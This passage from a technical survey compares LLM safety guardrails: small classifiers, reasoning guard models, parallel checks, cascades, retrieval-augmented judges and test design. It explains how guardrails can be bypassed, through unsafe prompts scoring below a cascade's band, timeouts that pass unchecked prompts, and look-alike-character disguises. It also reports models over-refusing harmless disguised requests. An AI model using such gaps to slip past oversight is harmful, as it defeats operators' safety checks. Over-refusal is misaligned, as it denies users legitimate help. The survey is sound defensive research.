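They also replaced the usual guard model with a much smaller judge, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the retrieved examples along with the prompt. A second version has 149 million. For 90% of prompts, the larger took at most 4.4 ms and the smaller 2.8 ms, compared with 43.8 ms for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and 46.7 ms for WildGuard (7 billion). Retrieval adds 2 ms, so the total with the larger classifier is about 6 ms, which is less than most encoders need. The timing may not include the longer input, because a classifier of the same size without retrieved examples took the same 4.38 ms. Even if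 reading the examples doubled the time, a small judge would still be far faster than an ordinary guard model.

### Whether written reasoning is worth its price

Many recent guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested what that adds. Na trained the same models twice on 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written argument for it. One version learned to write the argument and then the verdict, and the other learned to give the verdict alone. A third model, LeanGuard, is an encoder with 395 million parameters and a classification layer on top, so it can't generate text.

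The scores below are F1, averaged over three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

GuardReasoner, an existing reasoning guard trained on the same data, scored 82.05 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard's lead over both is small and may be partly due to its newer pre-training, as Na concedes. The Llama row is the cleaner comparison because only the reasoning differs, and there the reasoning made no difference.

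The reasoning also seems to come after the decision. When Na sampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. With false alarms held to 1%, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8%, while the reasoning guard's was 10.1% because its scores cluster near zero and one.

Na's estimate of a roughly hundredfold saving in computation is too high because its formula counts a full pass over the input for every token written. Software normally stores its work on earlier tokens, so each new token needs only about as much arithmetic as one input token. Writing 100 tokens after a 300-token input therefore takes about a third more arithmetic than processing the input alone. Using the larger model roughly triples the total, so the saving is around fourfold.

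Measured slowdowns from full written reasoning range from about three to thirteen times. Reasoning increases the delay more than the amount of computation, because the passes run one after another. On 500 prompts and one GPU, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured 0.664 seconds per prompt for a guard model that argues both sides before deciding, and 0.067 seconds for one that doesn't reason. It also cites a test by Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) in which free-form reasoning took 2.7 times as long as no reasoning, and a single sentence of reasoning took 1.35 times as long. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard model to reason in its internal activations instead of in text. It matched GuardReasoner's accuracy and ran 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner.

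For ordinary labelling, a model's judgement should take about one pass over the prompt, and a small model may be enough. But Na tested small reasoning models on standard benchmarks, which may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help with rules that need several steps or a lookup. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that reason over a policy the operator writes, and recommends them where policies change quickly or speed matters less. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing.

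An operator who wants the rationale for an audit can have the guard model write it after the verdict, as Class-RAG does. *Protect* (2025) sends the verdict to the gateway as soon as it appears, so the gateway can block or pass the prompt, and logs the rationale when it is ready. This removes the wait for the rationale but not the computation needed to write it.

### Running checks side by side

Most services run several checks on each prompt. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, runs them at the same time, as Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. For example, one check looks for personal data while another, Llama Guard 3, looks for unsafe topics. The user waits only as long as the slowest check takes. If one takes 40 ms and the other 300 ms, the wait is 300 ms instead of 340 ms.

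Cloudflare's claim that adding checks doesn't lengthen the wait is only roughly true. If each of ten checks is unusually slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, nearly 10% of prompts will have at least one slow check.

To limit such delays, Cloudflare cuts every analysis off after two seconds and uses only the checks that have finished. If Llama Guard hasn't finished, the prompt goes ahead without a verdict on unsafe topics. Uber is stricter with prompts that are too long, which make up 2.1% of its traffic. Its software rejects them before they reach the guard model. An operator has to choose between rejecting prompts that are not fully checked and letting them through, and letting them through gives attackers a reason to look for prompts that slow the check down.

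Cloudflare's checks still finish before the answering model sees the prompt. An operator could also start the answering model alongside the check and hold back the reply until the verdict arrives. The user then waits only for the slower of the two, but every blocked prompt uses some of the answering model's computing time. In some cases, OpenAI runs its safety reasoning in the background and intervenes if it finds something unsafe, which avoids the wait but may let the user see part of a harmful reply first.

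### A fast check, then a slow one

Running checks in parallel saves time but not computation. A cascade saves both by running a fast check on every prompt and a slow check only on prompts the fast check leaves uncertain. The fast check can use a similarity score, and the slow check can use a retrieval-augmented guard model.

The invented example of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, shows how this works. Suppose the operator blocks prompts that score 0.80 or higher, passes those below 0.70 and sends the rest to the guard model:

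| Similarity score | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 60 | 99 | blocked at once |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 25 | 495 | guard model decides |
| below 0.70 | 15 | 9,306 | passed at once |

The guard model receives 520 prompts, or 5.2% of the traffic. If encoding and search take 15 ms and the guard model takes 300 ms (both figures are invented), the mean time is

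15 + 0.052 × 300 = 30.6 ms

compared with 315 ms if every prompt went through both. The guard model's total running time falls from 50 minutes to 2.6.

Most users wait 15 ms, but the 520 wait 315 ms, a difference the mean does not show. Many of the 520 will be people like the worried relative (P2), whose prompt scores 0.79.

Suppose the guard model catches 20 of the 25 unsafe prompts it receives and wrongly blocks 99 of the 495 safe ones. The table compares the cascade with the alternatives. The last row is a cascade that never blocks on the score alone. It sends every prompt that scores 0.70 or higher to the guard model, whose error rates are assumed to be the same.

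| Set-up | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.80 alone | 60 | 99 | 15 ms |
| Threshold of 0.70 alone | 85 | 594 | 15 ms |
| Cascade | 80 | 198 | 30.6 ms |
| Cascade without instant blocking | 68 | 119 | 35.4 ms |

Compared with a threshold of 0.80 alone, the cascade blocks about 5 more safe prompts for each additional unsafe prompt it catches, while lowering the threshold to 0.70 blocks 19.8 more for each.

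The cascade allows the 15 unsafe prompts that score below 0.70 without sending them to the guard model, so it can catch at most 85 of the 100, however good that model is. The scammer's request (P1), which scores 0.62, gets through this way, as does any prompt whose disguise pushes its score below the band. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a three-step cascade and lists confident mistakes by the lightweight classifiers among the ways such systems fail.

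Lowering the bottom of the band is the obvious way to catch more of the missed prompts, but every extra 100 prompts sent to the guard model adds 3 ms to the mean response time. If the bottom is lowered to 0.60 and 1,500 prompts score above it, as in the earlier labelling example, the guard model receives 1,341 of them, including P1, and the mean rises to 55.2 ms. Checking a random 1% of the passed prompts in the background is a poor substitute, because that sample would contain on average 0.15 of the 15 missed prompts.

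A trained router can replace the fixed band. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router to predict which prompts a small guard model would misclassify and a larger one would classify correctly, and sends only those to the larger model. On all but one test set, the router picked these prompts more accurately than rules based on the small model's uncertainty.

### What cascades have saved in practice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a cascade that checks both prompts and replies against jailbreaks that ask for help with weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a small classifier screened everything and sent about 10% on to a larger one. The small classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms use some extra computing but don't annoy users. The last row of the table above shows this arrangement.

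The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one. If the large classifier's cost per exchange is 1, the cascade costs 0.43, of which 0.33 (77%) is for the small classifier and 0.10 for the large one. Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold saving over their earlier system. A newer version of the large classifier alone gave a threefold saving, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

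Most further savings had to come from the check that runs on everything, so Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the answering model computes anyway. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Operators who use another company's model usually can't read its activations, so an encoder is their nearest equivalent.

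A cascade can also be slower than its slow check alone. In COGNIT-Guard, the fast check took 38.91 ms and passed 7 of 130 test prompts on to a second model, for a mean of 41.63 ms. The second model needed only 21.77 ms per prompt, but handing a prompt over to it took another 28.80 ms, so sending every prompt there would have averaged about 50.6 ms. The cascade was about 9 ms faster than that, but it would have taken nearly twice as long as the second model alone if the handover had added no time. An estimate from precomputed features had put the same cascade at 11.47 ms, so operators should time the complete path.

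A similarity check followed by retrieval avoids this problem if both use the same encoder and library. Retrieval has to compute the embedding and find the nearest texts anyway, so the similarity check adds almost no computation for prompts that go on to the guard model.

The cascade saves less time as guard models get faster. With a guard model at Uber's median of about 25 ms, running both checks on every prompt would take 40 ms, compared with 16.3 ms for the cascade. Few users would notice the difference, and the guard model would also check the 15 unsafe prompts that the cascade lets through without it. Pal and colleagues tried a hybrid that decided very close matches by similarity and sent the rest to a language model. They rated it equal to the language model alone on speed, accuracy and transfer to new agents, but more complicated to run, and Uber deployed the language model alone.

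## Testing the two designs on the same data

Uber's engineers were able to drop their hybrid because they had compared it with the language model alone. An operator choosing between a similarity guardrail and a retrieval-augmented one needs a similar comparison. Published scores are rarely enough to decide, because guardrails from different papers usually differ in library, encoder, guard model and test prompts all at once.

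### Four systems, one library

A fair test uses one library, one encoder and one set of test prompts, and runs four systems on them:

- **Vote:** the k nearest stored texts vote, and closer texts count for more.
- **Model alone:** a guard model reads its instructions and the prompt.
- **Model with random examples:** the guard model also reads k labelled texts picked at random from the library.
- **Model with retrieved examples:** the guard model also reads the k labelled texts nearest to the prompt.

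In an invented example with a false alarm rate of 2%, recall is 52% for the vote, 70% for the model alone, 76% for the model with random examples and 80% for the model with retrieved examples.

| Comparison | Gain in recall | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples over model alone | 6 points | showing the model any labelled examples |
| Retrieved over random examples | 4 points | choosing the examples by similarity |
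| Retrieved examples over vote | 28 points | having a model judge the texts that the search found |
| Model alone over vote | 18 points | the model's training compared with the library |

The model with retrieved examples catches 80% of unsafe prompts, 28 points more than the vote, but only 4 of those points come from retrieval. The same model catches 70% with no examples and 76% with examples chosen without a search. An operator who tested only the vote and the model with retrieved examples might credit retrieval with the whole gap.

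The random examples must have the same mix of safe and unsafe labels as the retrieved ones, because the mix affects how readily a model answers "unsafe". Retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, as Class-RAG does, would put a vote at a disadvantage, because a vote relies heavily on how many of the nearest texts are unsafe. The operator can run the vote twice, once on the same texts the model reads and once on the k nearest texts regardless of label.

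The operator uses the same tuning prompts to set each system's threshold so that all four block the same share of safe prompts, then compares recall on the test prompts. Some hosted models return only a label, so the operator can't adjust their thresholds. The operator can instead measure such a model's false alarm rate and set the vote's threshold to produce the same rate.

Because every system judges the same prompts, only the prompts on which two systems disagree tell them apart. If system A catches b unsafe prompts that system B misses, and B catches c that A misses, McNemar's test uses

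z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With b = 45 and c = 25, A leads by 20 prompts and z is 2.4. With b = 120 and c = 100, A leads by the same 20 prompts, but z is only 1.3.

### Choosing the test prompts

The test set needs several groups of prompts, each with its own score, because an average depends on how many prompts of each kind the operator happened to include:

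- ordinary prompts from the service's own traffic
- safe prompts on the same topics as the unsafe ones, such as P2, the worried relative's question (the export-control study had no new on-topic questions, so its perfect refusal scores are hard to interpret)
- rewordings of stored unsafe prompts, from swapped synonyms to a complete change of framing like P1, the grandson's message
- unsafe prompts unlike anything in the library
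- disguised prompts, with safe and unsafe requests in the same disguises

To test the designs on prompts unlike anything in the library, the operator can first remove a whole kind of harm, such as fraud, from it. The vote can then compare a fraud prompt only with texts about other subjects, while the guard model can still use what it learned in training.

Apart from the deliberate rewordings, the test prompts should not overlap with the library. Ronchetti took the stored prompts only from the Aegis 2.0 training set and deleted any test prompt that matched a stored one exactly or shared its first 200 characters. For the dataset of answers about passages, where several questions often share a passage, he excluded every test example that used a passage or question from the library. A random split would have left many near-copies in both the library and the test set.

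Another check is to test a rule that uses only length and punctuation. If this rule does well on a set of test prompts, a high score on that set may reflect only where the safe and unsafe prompts came from. Kadadekar found that simple features of style separated safe and unsafe responses better than similarity to the average safe response did.

A test can also be so easy that good systems get similar scores. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to classify Arabic user prompts. A logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings reached 97% precision and 97% recall on a set with 1,930 unsafe prompts. A better system of either design could gain only about three points on either measure.

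### Why disguised safe prompts matter

Tests of disguised prompts often leave out the safe ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured what this omission hides. They sent four open answering models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The disguised requests came inside a template that announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. The table gives the percentage that each model refused:

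| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused harmful and harmless disguised requests equally often, but a test with only the harmful ones would rank it as the safest of four very similar models. Zhang's group call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. Llama's harm gap fell from 82 points in plain text to 0 in disguise, while Qwen kept a gap of 61. For a guardrail, the harm gap is recall minus the false alarm rate.

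They also sent the plain requests inside the template, with no characters changed. Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, up from 10%, so it was reacting mostly to the template. Qwen refused 12%, about as many as without the template, so the changed characters caused its extra refusals. An operator can use the same control to find out whether a guardrail's errors come from the encoded text or from the template around it.

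Results on harmful requests alone can also hide an improvement. Zhang's group tested published versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of its training. Between the earliest and latest versions tested, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which looks slightly worse. But refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

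All four models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and the results varied with the encoding. With a bold mathematical alphabet, for example, Llama kept a harm gap of 18 points, while Mistral refused everything because it couldn't read the text. But leaving safe prompts out of the test is a flaw whichever models are used, and it matters especially when comparing the two guardrail designs. A vote on an unsafe library may allow all garbled text, while a guard model may block everything it can't read. Neither separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, but recall on unsafe prompts alone would be near 0% for the vote and near 100% for the guard model, making the guard model look perfect.

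If the test uses an automatic judge to score the answering model's replies, the judge needs the same check. The first judge Zhang's group tried labelled 61% to 70% of the replies to plain harmless requests as successful jailbreaks, so they reported no attack success rates.

### A vote against a model

Nobody seems to have published the four-system test on unsafe user prompts. The closest is the EDDF experiment by Xiang and colleagues, in which a language model with retrieved examples did far better than a similarity score based on the same library. But that library held only summaries of jailbreak disguises and no safe texts, so the experiment was a poor test of how well a vote can work.

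*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, but on a different task. A distance-weighted vote and four language models used the same eight neighbours to classify each row of data from 19 public tables, on subjects such as health and finance. The vote averaged 85.50% accuracy. The best model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, averaged 85.26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three models trailed the vote by 1.9 to 3.5 points.

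The models helped mainly when the eight neighbours' labels split evenly. In those cases three of the four models beat the vote, Gemma 3 27B by 3.6 points, but all four did worse than the vote when the neighbours were also unusually far away. When five, six or seven neighbours had the same label, the vote beat every model on average, once by 9.9 points. When all eight agreed, there was almost no difference.

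Language models should do better on prompts than on table rows. A row of measurements gives a model little information beyond its neighbours, but a model can judge P1 by its meaning without any neighbours. Operators can still use the same analysis by grouping the test prompts by how many neighbours share a label. This would show whether the guard model is worth its running time on all prompts or only on those whose neighbours have mixed labels, which a cascade could send to it.

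### Nearest examples against random, fixed or no examples

Three studies compared ways of choosing examples for a model that judges posts or messages. Most of the people who wrote those posts and messages had no reason to disguise anything, so the results are not evidence about jailbreaks.

*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to find German posts that may be criminally insulting or defamatory. About 13% of the 3,263 labelled posts belonged to this class. Models that were given examples received eight, four from each class. The table shows the results for the best prompted model, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, with instructions that set out the legal test step by step. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The false alarm rates are approximate, calculated from the published precision and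 recall.

| System | Macro-F1 | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the closest post, by shared words | 0.644 | 36% | 8% |
| Model alone | 0.676 | 76% | 20% |
| Model with random examples | 0.717 | 79% | 17% |
| Model with retrieved examples | 0.733 | 74% | 13% |

Random examples raised the score by 0.041, and choosing them by similarity added only 0.016 more. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, since recall was slightly lower with retrieved examples than with none. A fixed set of eight examples did better than retrieval, at 0.754. Gnadt's group chose it by trying 30 random sets on 300 of the labelled posts, which may have inflated its score slightly. Retrieval didn't help every model, as Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.595 with random examples and 0.579 with the nearest ones across four kinds of instructions.

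The first row of the table isn't a fair test of voting among neighbours. It uses one neighbour instead of eight, finds it by shared words instead of embeddings, and has a much lower false alarm rate than the models. A vote using the same encoder might have done considerably better.

The label mix of the examples had a large effect. When 13% of the examples were criminally relevant, matching the share in the data, rather than half, Gemma's recall fell from 72% to 61% and that of EuroLLM, the weakest model, fell from 85% to 43%. Precision rose in both cases. Changing the mix thus works like moving a hidden threshold, and a test that changes both the examples and their label mix can't show which change caused the difference.

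None of these systems was accurate enough to act alone. Even in its best set-up, each prompted model missed 26% to 57% of the relevant posts. GPT-5.5 ranked first on recall when given only the titles of the laws and no examples, because it found every relevant post, but only 19% of the posts it flagged were relevant.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found that the nearest examples could do harm. They had models judge posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 random ones, of which only about 25 were unsafe. The models saw ten examples of each of nine kinds of violation, labelled by Bluesky's own moderation service, and ten safe posts. The table gives the false alarm rate on the random posts over all ten models:

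| How the examples were chosen | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Typical posts, closest to the average embedding of their label | 13.6% |
| Random posts | 17.2% |
| Posts closest to the one under review | 28.7% |

The label "rude" accounted for much of the increase, with 523 false alarms for typical examples and 1,247 for the nearest ones. Majumdar's group suggest that the models were matching superficial words and images. The library may also have contributed, because all its safe posts came from verified organisations such as news media, universities and government bodies. An ordinary user's crude joke probably had close neighbours among the posts labelled "rude" but nothing similar among the safe ones. The increase may therefore be due as much to the lack of similar safe posts as to retrieval itself. The strongest model, Gemini 3.5, largely avoided the problem and flagged less than 6% of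 the random posts, whichever kind of example it was given.

Gemini did equally well with typical examples (F1 of 0.59) and with Bluesky's written policy of about 3,000 words (F1 of 0.60). The benchmark has too few unsafe posts for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful. Judging all 4,000 posts cost $41 with the policy, $113 with typical examples and $494 with the nearest examples, which change with every post. Text prompts would cost less to judge, because many of these examples included images.

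*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians identified a health hazard in 165 of 2,000 messages. Three models judged each message twice, once with safety instructions alone and once with the eight nearest labelled messages added, retrieved from both classes.

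| Model | Recall alone | Recall with examples | False alarms alone | False alarms with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 21.8% | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 26.1% | 13.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

On 41 test cases that physicians wrote, the same examples raised recall from 81.5% to 100% for Claude, from 85.2% to 100% for GPT-5.5 and from 29.6% to 74.1% for Gemini. Testing only on these invented prompts would have made retrieval look like a clear success.

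Basu's group suggest that the search found less informative neighbours for the real messages because they contained more slang. This is hard to reconcile with their library, which came from the same messaging service. Another possibility is that the examples made Claude and GPT-5.5 less likely to flag any message, safe or unsafe, since both recall and false alarms fell. The models returned only a yes or no, so they can't be compared at equal false alarm rates. The group also didn't test random examples, which would have shown whether the choice of neighbours mattered.

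Basu's group also trained a classifier on sentence embeddings. At a false alarm rate of about 10%, it caught 13.3% of the hazards, fewer than Claude caught with examples at a false alarm rate of 8.2%. This favours the language model, but the group caution that the two methods also had different labelled data, so the gap may not be due to the type of method alone.

### Which published results can be compared

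Results are comparable when they come from the same test texts, library and model, apart from the one thing under test. These are the most useful such comparisons:

| Source | Texts | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG | image-generator prompts | model with no examples and with two to eight retrieved ones |
| EDDF | disguised jailbreaks | similarity score and model with retrieved examples |
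| Wang and colleagues | table rows | vote and model with the same neighbours |
| Gnadt and colleagues | German posts | model with no, random, retrieved and fixed examples |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Bluesky posts | model with random, typical and nearest examples |
| Basu and colleagues | patient messages | model with no examples and with retrieved ones |

Scores from different rows can't be compared directly, even when the rows name the same dataset. Ronchetti's tests of kNNGuard and Mou and Wu's test of retrieval both used versions of Aegis, but with different measures, models and selections of texts.

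Other results don't isolate either design. Ahmed and colleagues report 5.4% false alarms for a logistic regression on embeddings, which is a trained classifier, not a vote. GuardrailAgent, from Chang and colleagues, combines a similarity check with a language model's judgment. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) shows that retrieved labelled examples help on unsafe prompts, raising accuracy from 0.53 to 0.76 on one benchmark. But its judge is a graph neural network, which classifies a network of linked points, so the gain may not carry over to a language model.

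### A checklist for the operator

For every prompt, including the ones the guardrail allowed, log:

- the prompt, as far as privacy rules permit
- the versions of the encoder, library, guard model and instructions
- the nearest stored texts, with their labels and similarities
- the score, the threshold and the verdict
- the time each step took
- any later sign of an error, such as a complaint or a harmful reply

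When the guardrail makes a mistake, rerun the prompt through all four systems. The log and the four verdicts usually point to the part at fault:

| What the operator sees | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The vote allows an unsafe prompt, and every stored text is far from it | library | add similar unsafe prompts with safe partners |
| The vote blocks a safe prompt, and no safe text covers its topic | library | add a safe partner |
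| Most errors score just beyond the threshold, and moving it would fix many more than it causes | threshold | reset it on fresh labelled prompts |
| Safe and unsafe prompts get the same similarity scores | encoder | try another encoder, then a guard model |
| The guard model is right alone but wrong with retrieved examples | library or search | check the labels, then require a minimum similarity |
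| The guard model is wrong with and without relevant examples | guard model | rewrite the instructions, then try another model |
| Errors rise on every topic at once | a changed component | compare the logged versions |

A single mistake is a reason to fix a part. Changing the design takes a consistent result on the whole test set, at equal false alarm rates:

1. Replace a vote with a guard model if the model catches clearly more unsafe prompts, especially reworded ones, and better library texts and another encoder haven't closed the gap.
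2. Replace retrieved examples with a fixed set if the fixed set does as well. The software can then reuse its work on the examples, and the search is no longer needed.
3. Remove the examples if the model does as well alone. Before doing so, add examples of a new attack that the model misses and check whether it starts to catch similar prompts, since quick updates are the main reason to keep a library.
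4. Keep the vote, or go back to it, if it matches the guard model in every group of test prompts.
5. Use a cascade if the guard model's advantage is concentrated in prompts that the log can identify in advance, such as those whose neighbours have mixed labels.

How large an advantage must be to matter depends on the traffic, and the operator should decide this before seeing the results. In the invented example, the guard model with retrieved examples caught 28 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the vote did. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, the model blocks 28 more of them over 10,000 runs, or one more for every 357 runs. Choosing the examples by similarity instead of at random blocks 4 more, or one for every 2,500 runs.
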